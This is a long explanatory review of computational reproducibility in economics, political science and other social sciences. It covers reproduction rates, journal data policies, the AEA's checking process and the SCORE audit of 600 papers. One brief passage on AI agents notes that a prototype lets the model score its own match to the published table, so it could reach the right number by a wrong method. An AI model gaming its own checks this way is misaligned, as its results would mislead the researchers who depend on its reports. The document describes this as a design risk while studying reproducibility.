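# Large-scale automated reproduction of published social-science results: reproduction rates, causes of failure and the role of AI agents

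## What it means to reproduce a published result

To reproduce a published result is to run the same analysis on the same data and check whether it gives the same numbers. This is a modest test, since it requires no new data and does not question the method. Even so, many quantitative papers in economics, political science, psychology and sociology are never tested because their authors have not shared the data or the code, and some of those that are tested fail.

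Gary King (1995) proposed in *Replication, Replication* that a published work should come with enough information for a third party to redo its results without asking the author anything. Journals adopted the idea slowly. The American Economic Association began requiring its Data Editor to verify papers before acceptance only in 2019, according to BITSS, the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences. Checking the large older literature by hand takes a great deal of trained labour. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) note in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* that recent crowd-sourced efforts needed hundreds of researchers to cover a negligible share of what journals have published. This has led to interest in automation, first with scripts that rerun deposited code and now with AI systems that can run code and fix it.

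### Reproduction, robustness check, replication

In an invented study, a city holds a lottery among 1,200 unemployed residents and gives 600 of them a free bus pass. Researchers count the days each person works over the next six months, and their article reports that the pass raised days worked by 3.1, with a standard error of 1.2 and a p-value of 0.01. The 3.1 is a regression coefficient, which is the average change in the outcome associated with a one-unit change in one variable when the model holds its other variables fixed. Here, the one-unit change is having a pass instead of none. The standard error measures the precision of the estimate, roughly how much it would vary if the researchers drew new samples. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the pass had no effect.

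A reproduction starts from the authors' own files. A second researcher downloads the data and the code, runs the code, and looks for 3.1.

A robustness check keeps the data and changes a defensible decision. If the authors dropped 50 people who moved away during the six months, someone who keeps them in may get 1.9, which shows that the size of the effect depends on that decision. A replication needs new data, here from another lottery with other participants, in a different city or in the same one a year later. It may give 0.4. A study can reproduce exactly and still fail to replicate. A finding can also hold up in new data although nobody can reproduce the original table, perhaps because the authors lost the file.

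*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a consensus report from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, defines "reproducibility" as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and "replicability" as consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) classifies robustness checks as a separate type of reproducibility, since they use the same data. It also distinguishes the case in which the second researcher lacks the code, or the exact dataset the code ran on, and has to rebuild it from the description in the paper.

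The literature does not use these terms consistently. Political scientists and economists long used "replication" to mean reproduction, as King's title does, and many still do. The term "replication package" comes from that usage, as Xu and Yang (2026) point out in *Scaling Reproducibility*, although the package serves reproduction. In computer science, the Association for Computing Machinery adopted the opposite definitions in 2016, using "replicability" for reuse of an author's own files. The economist Michael Clemens has pointed out that when a "replication" fails, readers can't tell from the word alone whether two competent people disagree about method or somebody committed fraud. It is therefore safer to classify a study by what the researchers did, whatever term they used.

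### What a replication package contains

Vilhuber, Schmutte and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing Reproducibility and Replicability*, define a replication package as the data, computer code and instructions for one specific publication. The instructions are usually in a text file called README. Authors who use the Social Science Data Editors' *template README*, which editors at a number of journals endorse, state where the data came from, how an outsider can get them (registration, fees, applications), and what computing power and software the work needs. They also give separate instructions for preparing the data and running the analysis. *Overcoming Barriers to Computational Reproducibility* (2026) lists the full specification of the software environment as a requirement, alongside the data and the complete code. This specification matters because old programs go out of use. Across the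 48 economics and political science papers that Kohler and colleagues studied, the average package held 5,324 lines of code, mostly in the statistical languages Stata and R.

In the bus-pass study, the raw data would be two files, the city's lottery list and the state's wage records. BITSS's *Chapter 3 Assessment* defines raw data as files in the form the authors obtained them, unedited except for the removal of names. A cleaning script joins the two files, deletes duplicates, removes the 50 people who moved, and adds up days worked. This produces the final analysis data, a table with 1,150 rows, one per person. An analysis script then runs the regression on those rows and writes the coefficient, standard error and p-value into the published table. A real paper may have dozens of such scripts, each reading a file that another one wrote. If a merging script in the middle is missing, a reproducer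 can still run the scripts before and after it, but cannot show that the later scripts' input came from the earlier scripts' output.

Many packages deliberately leave out the early part of the chain from raw data to published result. The sample file list in the Review of Economic Studies' *Template README and Guidance*, for example, shows a package that omits a confidential raw file but includes the derived dataset used to produce two tables and a figure. Rerunning such a package tests the analysis script but not the cleaning. This gap matters because two researchers who clean the same database differently end up with different final datasets, as the National Academies observe. Some of the large databases that economists use also keep growing, so the same query returns different rows a year later.

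### Four choices behind a reproduction rate

Published reproduction rates range from 4% to well above 90%. Papers and journal rules differ, but a good part of the spread comes from four decisions researchers make when they calculate the rate: which papers to include in the denominator, whether to start from raw or final analysis data, how much repair to allow, and how closely a recomputed number must match the published one.

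A reproduction rate depends on its denominator. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 40 have a replication package, 30 of those packages run from start to finish, and 27 of the 30 give the published results. The reproduction rate is then 27% of all papers, 67.5% of papers with a package, or 90% of packages that run. A reader who picks a paper at random has a 27% chance of being able to reproduce its results. The 67.5% is relevant to an editor who wants to know whether authors deposit usable files. The 90% measures how often working code gives the published results.

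In real audits, too, the reproduction rate depends on which papers are counted. Dewald, Thursby and Anderson tried in 1986 to reproduce 54 macroeconomics papers and succeeded with two, or 4%. They had data and code for only nine, and Dreber and Johannesson put the rate among those at 22%. In Xu and Yang's sample of 384 political science articles, 237 were fully reproducible, which is 62% of the sample and 94% of the 251 articles with accessible data and code that could run.

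BITSS offers a ten-level scale for each table or figure that takes into account the starting point of the reproduction. At level 5, the final analysis data and the analysis code yield the published output. Level 10 requires every step to work from the raw data onward, and BITSS describes it as an aspiration that most current research may not reach. If only eight of the 27 successful packages in the example included raw data and cleaning code, requiring raw data would limit the reproduction rate to at most 8%, even though the quality of the work had not changed.

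Reproductions differ in how much repair they require. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues use the term "push-button reproduction" for cases that need almost nothing beyond running the code on the data. BITSS defines "minimal effort" as at most one hour of work, excluding computing time. Some fixes don't change the analysis, such as correcting a file path that exists only on the author's laptop or installing a missing software package. Others require judgement, such as when a script is missing and the reproducer has to guess what it did. Xu and Yang's software repaired coding errors in ten studies, and they count all ten as fully reproducible.

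In the 100-paper example, suppose six of the ten packages that stopped did so only because of a bad file path, and five of those six match the published results once somebody corrects the path.

| Denominator | No repair | File paths corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 27 of 100 (27%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| Papers with a package | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Packages that run | 27 of 30 (90%) | 32 of 36 (89%) |

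Repair raises the reproduction rate among papers with a package by more than twelve percentage points. It slightly lowers the rate among packages that run, because repaired packages match the published results a little less often than those that ran without repair.

Whether a result counts as reproduced depends on how closely the numbers must match. Xu and Yang round each recomputed coefficient to as many decimals as the paper prints and require an exact match. Under that rule, a recomputed 3.14 matches the bus-pass study's 3.1, while 3.16 rounds to 3.2 and fails. Under a looser rule, which Miske and colleagues call approximate reproduction, a value can be up to 15% away from the original (and a p-value up to 0.05 away), so 3.5 would pass. In SCORE, the large audit that Miske and colleagues report, 54% of tested papers reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately, according to the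 Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

A match rule must also specify which numbers it covers. Xu and Yang compare point estimates in the main text's regression tables, leave out figures, descriptive tables and standard errors, and call a paper fully reproducible only if every estimate matches. Miske and colleagues check individual claims, where the sample size or the p-value can count as well. One mismatched coefficient among sixty therefore prevents a paper from being rated fully reproducible under the first rule, but may never be checked under the second. BITSS advises against yes-or-no verdicts on whole papers, largely because a paper contains several claims, each with its own tables, and some may reproduce when others do not.

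### What a successful reproduction leaves open

Suppose the bus-pass researchers' cleaning script mistakenly marks people with no wage record as missing instead of giving them zero days worked, and the regression drops them without warning. Anyone who runs the script repeats the mistake and gets 3.1, so the reproduction succeeds even though the number is wrong.

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 paper on public debt linked debt above 90% of GDP to sharply lower growth and became central to arguments for austerity. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* how Herndon and co-authors later traced the headline conclusion to a spreadsheet error, the exclusion of available observations and an unusual way of weighting countries. Recalculating the original spreadsheet would have returned the published figure, so finding the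 error required someone to check what the formulas did.

A result based on invented data can also be reproduced, provided the code runs on them. Vilhuber and colleagues warn that packages "may be reproducible, but wrong", and point to the discussion around a field experiment on dishonesty in which other researchers reported evidence of fraud. Rerunning the code also cannot fix a weak design. If the city had given passes to whoever asked for one, the people with passes might simply have been keener to find work, and a rerun of the regression would still produce the same coefficient, standard error and p-value.

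A reproduction can fail even when the finding is true, because the package is incomplete or the person doing the reproduction made a mistake. Dreber and Johannesson add that a count of exact matches does not show whether the mismatches are random or tend to make the published results look better. A reproduction tests only whether the published numbers follow from the deposited data and code. Later work that builds on a paper needs at least this to be true.

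### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is an AI system, trained on a very large amount of text, that can read papers and write code. By itself it only produces text, but it becomes an agent when other software, called a scaffold, lets it open files, run code, read error messages and try again without a person directing each step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial scaffolds; OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are open-source. An agent's success rate depends on both the model and the scaffold. Kohler and colleagues ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in three scaffolds and got the best reproductions from OpenCode. They attribute this to the model processing much more text there, which also cost more.

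Systems differ considerably in how much they leave to the model. In Kubota and colleagues' prototype, the model reads the paper and the codebook, writes analysis code from scratch, and receives any errors back for another attempt. It also scores the agreement between its output and the published table from 0 to 100, and the loop stops when the score reaches 95 or the attempts run out. The model therefore judges whether its own output matches, and because the system revises its code with access to the published answer, it could reach the right number by a wrong method. In Xu and Yang's pipeline, the model only directs the work, by interpreting failures and choosing among recovery steps that the researchers defined in advance. Fixed code does all the estimation, so a given version of the pipeline returns identical numbers whenever it runs on the same files.

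## Economics, finance and management journals: from requesting data to checking packages

Economics journals tightened their rules on data over about forty years. In the 1980s, anyone redoing a published result usually had to write to the author, who might not reply. From the mid-2000s, leading journals made authors deposit their data and code, but mostly didn't run the code. Since 2019 the American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes eight journals, has rerun the code before an article appears. Researchers have measured reproduction rates under each system, but their methods differed somewhat.

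### Writing to the authors

Dewald, Thursby and Anderson spent two years collecting programs and data from authors in the Journal of Money, Credit and Banking, but reproduced only two of 54 papers. Most of the failures leave open whether the published numbers were right, because the three economists had no usable files for those papers. The failure of seven of the nine papers with usable files is more worrying. The economists concluded that inadvertent errors were commonplace in published empirical work.

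Herbert, Kingi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reproducibility of Economics Research*, cite a rate of 13% for this project instead of 4%, presumably because they count successes less strictly.

Econometrica had a data policy as early as 1933, but surveys that Herbert and colleagues cite found that only 27 of 333 economics journals regularly published data and code in 2013. By 2017, 54% of 343 journals had some kind of data policy, though a journal can have a policy without publishing the files.

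### Deposited but not checked

The AEA announced a data and code policy in 2003, and its flagship journal, the American Economic Review, had one in force by 2005. Vilhuber (2022), the AEA's first data editor, writes that these early efforts made packages more available but not necessarily more reproducible, and two audits support his view.

Andrew Chang and Phillip Li (2022), in *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, tried to reproduce 67 macroeconomics papers from 13 well-regarded journals, some of which required authors to deposit files. They used a lenient standard, counting a paper as reproduced if its main qualitative finding came out again. Without contacting anyone, they reproduced 22 papers, or 33%. They then asked authors for help and excluded six papers with confidential data and two that needed software they did not own, which raised the result to 29 of 59, or 49%.

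Missing files were again the largest cause of failure. Excluding papers with confidential data, Chang and Li got data and code for 29 of the 35 papers whose journals required a deposit (83%) and for 11 of the 26 whose journals did not (42%). The other 21 papers lacked complete files, including six whose journals did not enforce their deposit rule. About nine more papers had files that did not reproduce the published finding.

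Herbert and colleagues studied the American Economic Journal: Applied Economics, which had required deposits from its first issue. Between 2014 and 2018 they gave its articles to undergraduates who knew Stata and MATLAB. The students could use only what the authors had put on the journal's website, and nobody contacted the authors. One student first recorded whether the data, programs and instructions were present and rated the expected difficulty from 1 to 5. Then a student, often the same one, ran the code, changing as little as possible and logging every change.

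Of 303 articles, 98 relied on confidential or proprietary data, which ruled them out. The students made 162 attempts to reproduce the others. They fully reproduced 68 (42%), partly reproduced 69 (43%), and failed with the remaining 25. The full reproduction rate was 25% of all the articles they assessed. Even articles that reproduced needed complex changes to the code, and a substantial number of packages ran but gave different results from the article.

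A more experienced team would probably have done better, because the students had little time and training. Emailing the author might also have solved some problems quickly. But the design does test whether any researcher could use the files, as the policy was meant to ensure. Herbert and colleagues also found that reproducible articles did not attract more citations, so authors had little to gain from the extra work.

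### Management Science before and after 2019

The journal *Management Science* introduced a data and code disclosure policy in 2019. For *Reproducibility in Management Science* (2024), Miloš Fišar, Ben Greiner and colleagues recruited more than 700 reviewers to assess nearly 500 of the journal's articles from before and after the policy.

Before the policy, authors voluntarily supplied replication materials for 12% of articles, and reviewers could fully or largely reproduce 55% of those. Under the policy, reviewers could fully or largely reproduce 68% of all articles, and more than 95% of those for which they could get the data and had the necessary software and hardware. For 29% of articles under the policy, at least some of the data was unavailable to the reviewer. Other causes of failure were missing code, errors that reviewers could not resolve, poor documentation, and code that was too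 complex or needed too much computing power. Rates differed considerably between fields, mainly because some fields use more restricted data.

Most of the improvement came from more articles having public materials. The share of all articles that an outsider could reproduce from those materials rose from about 7% (55% of the 12% that had materials) to 68%, while the share among articles with materials rose from 55% to 68%.

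| Study | Rule on sharing | Rate among all papers | Rate among papers with usable materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewald, Thursby and Anderson | On request | 4% | 22% |
| Chang and Li, with authors' help | Required at some journals | 43% | 73% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Required, lightly enforced | 25% | 42% |
| Fišar and colleagues, before 2019 | Voluntary | about 7% | 55% |
| Fišar and colleagues, after 2019 | Required | 68% | over 95% |

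The last column is only roughly comparable because the teams defined usable materials differently and used different rules for what counts as a match.

### A thousand tests in finance

Missing data are the main cause of failure in the studies above, which makes it hard to see how often code fails when the data are available. In *Computational Reproducibility in Finance*, Christophe Pérignon, Olivier Akmansoy and colleagues (2024) tested this using the work of 168 research teams that had each answered the same six questions from the same raw data. Rerunning the teams' code on those data exactly reproduced 52% of the 1,008 results.

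Since all the teams had the same data, the failures must come from the code, its documentation or the computing environment. Results reproduced more often when the team had better coding skills and put in more effort. They reproduced less often when the question was more technical, when the code was more complex, and when the team's answer was far from those of other teams. This last pattern is a problem for readers of the literature, because unusual answers may attract more attention. The teams also overestimated how likely their own results were to reproduce.

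The teams produced these results for a research project, and no journal had checked their files, so the 52% is not a reproduction rate for finance journals. The rule for counting a match was also much stricter than the "largely reproduced" standard at Management Science.

### How the AEA checks a package

Vilhuber became data editor in 2018, and his group at Cornell began processing manuscripts in September 2019. By then the American Journal of Political Science was already verifying articles before publication. The Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Jira workflow*, the manual for checkers, describes the Cornell group's procedure.

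The check begins once a journal's editor has conditionally accepted an article. The authors deposit their package, normally in the association's own repository, and fill in a form about data and code. A supervisor then assigns the case according to its complexity, the software it needs and its urgency, for example if an author is about to come up for tenure. The checker is nearly always an undergraduate with about 20 hours of training.

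Before running any code, the checker writes a preliminary report on whether the README is complete enough to follow, whether the data are accessible, and whether the lab has or can get the right software and hardware. If a reproduction looks feasible, the checker sets up the computing environment and runs the code, which almost always involves some debugging. If the debugging takes too long or doesn't work, the package goes back to the authors with an account of what the checker tried.

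If the code runs, the checker compares each table and figure with the manuscript. Every result must match to the last decimal unless the README explains why it won't. The data editor then accepts the package, accepts it with minor changes that require no new run, or asks for substantive changes and reviews the package again. In extremely rare cases, when a problem casts doubt on the results, he sends the manuscript back to the journal's editor and possibly the referees. As of 2024, no such case had ended in a final rejection.

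Reports and revisions continue until the package is acceptable, according to the AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next*. The article becomes "forthcoming" only after that.

A sample report posted by the AEA Data Editor shows the kinds of problems reported to authors. The checker had to change many file paths by hand and install three add-on commands that were not listed in the README. One program stopped because the variable "child_age" did not exist in the data. Programs for several appendix figures were missing. The README did not include information on where an outsider could get the data, and the article did not cite the data.

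The sample report lists mismatches between the article and the output of its code. One appendix table printed 0.388 where the code gave 0.338, which looks like a typing error. In the main text, a standard error was 0.763 in the article and 0.046 in the output. In another appendix table, several standard errors disagreed: 0.090 in print against 0.067 from the code, 0.115 against 0.086, and 0.300 against 0.224. Each printed value is about 1.34 times the recomputed one, which suggests that the authors changed one setting in how they calculated standard errors without updating both the table and the code. A reader could not have found this without the package.

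One sample report does not show how common each problem is. The AEA Data Editor's running totals from 2025 are about 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports, or 1.6 reports per manuscript, and the lab now handles around 400 articles a year. *Best Practices for Reproducible Science* (Vilhuber, 2025), a talk from April of that year, gives 2,389 manuscripts and 4,440 reports, or nearly 1.9 per manuscript, so the two manuscript counts must have been made on somewhat different bases. On either count, many packages must go back to their authors at least once. The totals don't include the share of packages that reproduced on the first attempt, which would be the closest equivalent to the rates in the table.

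### When the data are confidential

A third of the articles that Herbert and colleagues assessed used data that the authors could not share. In such cases, the February 2026 version of the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* still requires authors to publish all their code, including the programs that clean the raw data. They must explain how an independent researcher could apply for access to the data, what it costs and how long it takes. They must also keep the data for at least five years after publication and give reasonable help to people who try to reproduce the work. An offer to share data "upon request" is generally not enough if the authors decide who gets them.

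The terms of data access determine whether anyone reruns the analysis in such an article. If authors are allowed to share the data with the data editor but not publish them, the lab accepts a private copy, runs the check and deletes the files, according to the American Economic Association's answers to authors.

When the data cannot leave a government office or a company, the data editor may ask an outsider who already has access to do the check. Under the American Economic Association's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications*, this person must have had no part in the project and must disclose any conflict of interest. They get the code from the data editor, not the author, and rely on the README alone for instructions. Vilhuber said in his 2025 talk that this happens about a dozen times a year.

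For some articles neither route works, and the association acknowledges that it will not always be able to run the code. The journal's editor then decides whether to publish. An article in an AEA journal may therefore have passed a documentation review even though no one outside the author team has reproduced its numbers.

### Did the rules cause the improvement?

Reproduction rates are higher under stricter rules. Herbert and colleagues compare their own result with the 13% they cite for Dewald, Thursby and Anderson and suggest that transparency policies help. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the two projects looked at different journals some thirty years apart, and one requested files from authors while the other took them from a website. Over those decades, storage also became cheap, the internet made files easy to share, and researchers moved to a few common statistical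 programs. These changes would have raised reproduction rates without any new rule.

The Management Science comparison is better because it covers a single journal over a few years. It provides strong evidence that the 2019 sharing requirement made files more available. Only 12% of authors shared materials when sharing was voluntary, and it is hard to think of anything else in 2019 that would have made most of the others start.

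The evidence is weaker on whether the policy improved the packages themselves. Authors who shared before 2019 did so voluntarily and were probably more careful than average. If so, the rise from 55% to 68% understates the policy's effect, because it compares the most willing authors with nearly everybody. But other biases exaggerate the effect. Older code has had more time to break as software changes, norms were shifting across the social sciences in those years, and authors who disliked the policy could have sent their papers elsewhere.

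Chang and Li compared journals with and without a requirement over the same years, so changes over time can't explain why files were available for 83% of papers in the first group and 42% in the second. However, the journals that adopted requirements early may have attracted authors who would have kept better records anyway.

A more convincing design would compare journals that changed their rules with journals that did not. Suppose the reproduction rate rose from 40% to 90% at the journals that changed their rules and from 40% to 55% at the others over the same years. If the rates at both sets would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the new rules would account for about 35 of the 50 percentage points.

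When the AEA's lab has the data and can run the code, the AEA does not publish an article until its package works. A high reproduction rate at publication is therefore almost guaranteed, so it can't be used as proof that the system works. The useful measure is how often outsiders can rerun the same packages years later on their own computers. Herbert and colleagues found a rate of 42%, which can serve as a baseline. Undergraduates could follow the same instructions with the same journal's post-2019 articles to test how far the rate rises above it.

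### What a check costs

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, a trial of research teams with and without ChatGPT, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that human checking costs an average of about $365 per study across ten top economics journals, and that the AEA data editor's work costs about $750 per article.

The association's accounts suggest that the cost is now higher. The American Economic Association's *Financial Statements and Supplementary Information* (2026) list $397,481 for the "data editor project" in 2024 and $373,268 in 2025, or between $930 and $1,000 per article at around 400 articles a year. Some of the money may pay for other work, such as guidance for authors, but the accounts leave out Cornell's contribution. According to the AEA Data Editor, the university waives tuition for the graduate students involved and provides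 all the computing time. The Data Editor also expects the association to cut the budget in the coming years.

These sums are small for a rich association checking new articles in its journals. The project accounted for about 3% of the AEA's operating expenses in 2025. Checking the existing literature would cost far more. The top 50 economics journals published 126,505 articles between 1974 and 2014, according to a count that Herbert and colleagues cite. At $365 each, checking them all would cost about $46 million. The bill would be lower because many of those articles are theoretical and have no data to rerun. But a large part of the rest appeared before journals required a deposit, so a checker would have to start by writing to the authors, as Dewald, Thursby and Anderson did.

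## The SCORE audit of 600 papers from 62 journals

Nobody has funded a check of the whole older literature, but a random sample can suggest what one would find. Miske and colleagues published the broadest such audit in *Nature* in April 2026, covering 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The audit was part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to find out whether people and algorithms can predict which published claims will hold up. In a separate SCORE replication study, about half of 164 papers held up on new data, according to the Center for Open Science.

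Shared data were available for 144 of the 600 papers (24.0%). For 38 others, the team found the underlying sources, such as census files, and could try to rebuild the dataset. Analysts tested 143 of these 182 papers. They reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately.

These are the published totals. The accepted manuscript counts 146 papers with authors' data and 145 tested, with rates of 52.6% and 72.1%. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* gives the published rates, while the University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* gives the manuscript's. The breakdowns below by material, field and journal policy all come from the manuscript.

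### How the team chose papers and claims

The team picked 62 well-regarded journals through informal nominations. These journals published more than 27,000 papers over the ten years. The team drew a stratified sample of 3,000, aiming for five papers per journal per year, and then drew 600 of those at random. This comes to about ten papers per journal, so a small journal counts as much as a large one.

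The audit included only papers that reported a statistically significant test supporting a claim in the abstract. It therefore mostly covers main findings, which authors presumably check more carefully than a robustness table in an appendix.

Coders extracted one claim from each of 400 papers. From the other 200, which the team selected partly because they looked feasible to test, coders extracted all the main claims, including non-significant ones. Of the 145 papers tested, 59 had more than one claim tested, and one had 37.

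To stop such papers from dominating the result, Miske and colleagues weighted each claim by one over the number of claims tested in its paper. If the bus-pass study had four tested claims and three were reproduced, it would add 0.75 to the count of reproduced papers. This is why the published count of precisely reproduced papers, 76.6, is not a whole number. The weighting lowers the rates because papers with many tested claims did better than average. With all 553 claims weighted equally, the rates are 61.8% for precise reproduction and 80.1% for at least approximate reproduction.

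### What counted as a match

A claim in SCORE can include several numbers, such as the sample size, the coefficient, the test statistic and the p-value. A reproduction was precise if all of them matched the reported values, and approximate if at least one differed but all were within 15% of the reported values, or within 0.05 for p-values. Otherwise the claim counted as not reproduced.

Suppose the bus-pass paper reports 3.1 extra days of work, 1,150 people and a p-value of 0.01. An analyst who gets 3.3 days, 1,162 people and a p-value of 0.02 has approximately reproduced the claim. One who gets 2.5 days has failed, even with the right number of people, because 2.5 is 19% below 3.1. The rule for p-values is loose enough that a change from 0.03 to 0.07 passes, although most journals would treat only the first as significant.

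The scoring was also lenient in that, for the 62 claims that more than one team tried to reproduce, Miske and colleagues kept the attempt that came closest to the original. This makes sense for finding out whether a result can be reproduced at all, but a researcher who tries once should expect to succeed somewhat less often.

The analysts themselves judged that 62% of papers were successfully reproduced. That is about halfway between the precise and approximate rates, so evidently only some of them counted an approximate match as a success.

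### Three quarters of the papers came without data

Coders looked for data in each paper and its supplements, then spent up to ten minutes searching the web. If data or code were still missing, the team emailed the corresponding author. In the end, the team had both data and code for 122 papers, only data for 24, only code for 24, and neither for 430.

Of the 146 datasets, 90 were online and 56 came directly from the authors, according to counts by journal in the manuscript's supplement. Writing to authors therefore produced data for about 11% of the 510 papers that had none online. The team sent its requests sporadically between 2020 and 2023, when pandemic lockdowns kept some researchers away from their files, and some emails may have ended up in spam folders. A more persistent team would probably have obtained more datasets.

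| Field | Papers | With authors' data | Of which public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 85 | 46 (54%) | 37 |
| Economics | 102 | 40 (39%) | 33 |
| Psychology | 146 | 33 (23%) | 15 |
| Business | 119 | 16 (13%) | 3 |
| Sociology | 79 | 9 (11%) | 2 |
| Education | 69 | 2 (3%) | 0 |

Outside political science and economics, only 20 of 413 papers had public data. An automated system that relies on downloadable files would have data for very few papers in those fields from this period.

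Data availability in the two leading fields is even higher without the subfields grouped with them, at 69% for political science papers excluding public administration and 51% for economics papers excluding finance. All 11 papers whose authors said the data were restricted were in economics. The team counted these data as unavailable, although an outsider could in principle apply for or buy access to most of them.

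### Where the information is lost

Reproduction rates depended heavily on what the analyst had to work with.

| Starting material | Papers tested (weighted) | Precise | At least approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Dataset rebuilt from sources | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

In the published version, the rates with data and code are slightly higher, at 77% and 91%.

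Of the papers with both data and code, 62.6% were push-button reproductions. The team told analysts to spend up to 30 minutes on this attempt, excluding computing time, but did not enforce the limit. Further work on the code raised the precise reproduction rate to 75.0%. Another 13% of papers came close, and 12% failed. The failures may be due to problems in the deposited files, for example if the authors deposited an earlier version of the code than the one that produced the published table. Someone may also have copied a number wrongly into the article, or the software may have changed since.

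Without the code, the rate of precise reproduction is 32 percentage points lower, but the rate of at least approximate reproduction is only 15 points lower. An analyst can thus usually get near the published number from the article's text, but often cannot match it exactly, because articles seldom include details such as how the program handled missing answers or which of several formulas it used for the standard errors.

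Rebuilding the dataset lowers the precise rate by another 32 points, and this time the approximate rate falls by a similar amount, 35 points. The analyst now has to repeat the cleaning as well. In the bus-pass study, someone starting from the lottery list and the wage records might identify 48 people who moved away, where the authors found 50. The sample would then have 1,152 people instead of 1,150, which is enough to rule out a precise reproduction. Many such decisions can add up to a very different dataset, and more than 60% of the papers whose datasets were rebuilt missed the 15% limit.

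The gaps between the rows probably overstate what is lost at each step, because each row contains different papers. Nearly half of the 24 papers with data but no code were in psychology, and authors who can't find their code may have kept poorer records overall. The middle row is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for its precise rate runs from 26% to 63%. Analysts also cause some of the failures. Miske and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people reproducing the same result don't always agree, and perhaps disagree more when they start from source data. A cleaner test would have different analysts reproduce the same papers, some analysts with the authors' code and some without.

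Still, the rows are in the expected order, and the gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be chance. The gap also affects how to read the headline rate of 53.6%, which combines all three situations. Without the rebuilt datasets, the manuscript's figures give rates of 68% for precise reproduction and 85% for approximate reproduction among papers whose authors supplied data.

### Fields and journal policies

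Among the papers tested, analysts precisely reproduced 67% in economics, 65% in political science and 38% in the other four fields combined. The rates were closer under the looser standard of approximate reproduction, at 73%, 83% and 65%. Many papers in the other four fields reproduced only approximately, which is consistent with their authors sharing less code. By the supplement's rounded counts, analysts precisely reproduced none of the eight education papers tested and approximately reproduced four.

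These differences are weak evidence of whether a field's findings are true. Anna Lou Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared SCORE's measures in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* and found that education had the lowest estimated reproducibility but the highest estimated replicability, though with wide margins of error.

Journal policy might explain the gap between fields. Miske and colleagues used published studies, emails to editors and archived web pages to reconstruct when each of the 62 journals began to require data, code or a reproducibility check.

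| Journal's requirement at publication | Authors' data available | Papers tested (weighted) | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 of 511 (16%) | 87 | 40% |
| Data | 14 of 16 (88%) | 14 | 71% |
| Data and code | 45 of 68 (66%) | 40 | 72% |
| Data, code and a check | 5 of 5 (100%) | 4 | 65% |

Data were available far more often where journals required them, which matches what happened at *Management Science* after 2019. Such rules very plausibly increased availability, even if the journals that adopted them also differed in other ways.

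It is less clear that the rules made the shared files better. The precise rate is about 30 percentage points higher under any of the requirements than under none, but policy and field are hard to separate. In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals had at least one of the three requirements, compared with 7% of the others. The model that Miske and colleagues fitted to the policy data does not adjust for field, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

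The other problem is that most of the rebuilt datasets probably belong to papers from journals with no requirement, which published 429 of the 454 papers without authors' data. If 35 of the 87 tested papers in that group were rebuilds, and 11% of those reproduced precisely, as rebuilds did across the whole audit, the other 52 would have a precise rate of about 60%. The gap would then shrink from 30 points to around 11. The requirements would still matter a great deal, but mainly because analysts got the authors' files and did not have to rebuild the datasets.

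Nor can the audit show whether checks before publication work, since only four tested papers came from journals that ran them.

The published abstract also reports higher reproducibility for more recent papers. In the manuscript, this seems to be because newer papers were modestly more likely to have data available. Among the papers that analysts tested, publication year made no detectable difference to reproducibility.

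### From 143 papers to the literature

The 600 papers are a random sample, but the 143 tested papers are not, because analysts could only test a paper if they could get data. Analysts also chose which papers to work on, based on their knowledge of the topic, methods and software, and left 39 of the 182 available papers untested. The 73.5% rate therefore applies to the tested papers, and extending it to the other 457 requires assuming that their results would reproduce at a similar rate.

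Without any assumption about the untested papers, the reproduction rate could be anywhere from 17.5% to 94%. Analysts reproduced the equivalent of 105 of the 600 papers at least approximately, which gives the lower figure. The upper figure assumes that every untested paper would have reproduced too. Miske and colleagues also arrive at 17.5%, by multiplying the share of papers with data by the success rate, and call it a minimum that more effort could only raise. It measures how much of this literature someone has been able to verify, but it counts every paper without data as a failure.

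Part of the bias comes from the mix of fields and is easy to correct. Political science and economics make up 31% of the sample but 51% of the papers with a completed reproduction, and they have higher reproduction rates. Weighting each field by its share of the 600 papers lowers the manuscript's precise rate from 53% to about 47% and its approximate rate from 72% to about 69%, so the mix of fields does not distort the result very much.

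Differences between authors within a field are harder to account for. As with the voluntary sharers at *Management Science*, the authors who supplied data may be more careful than the rest, in which case the untested papers would do worse. The journals with a data requirement offer a partial test. The team got data for 64 of their 89 papers (72%), which leaves less room for selection. Analysts precisely reproduced about 71% of the papers they tested from these journals and at least approximately reproduced 82%, so the rates do not fall sharply when most authors share. But these journals were nearly all in economics and political science. For education, where two authors out of 69 shared data, the audit provides almost no evidence about the typical paper.

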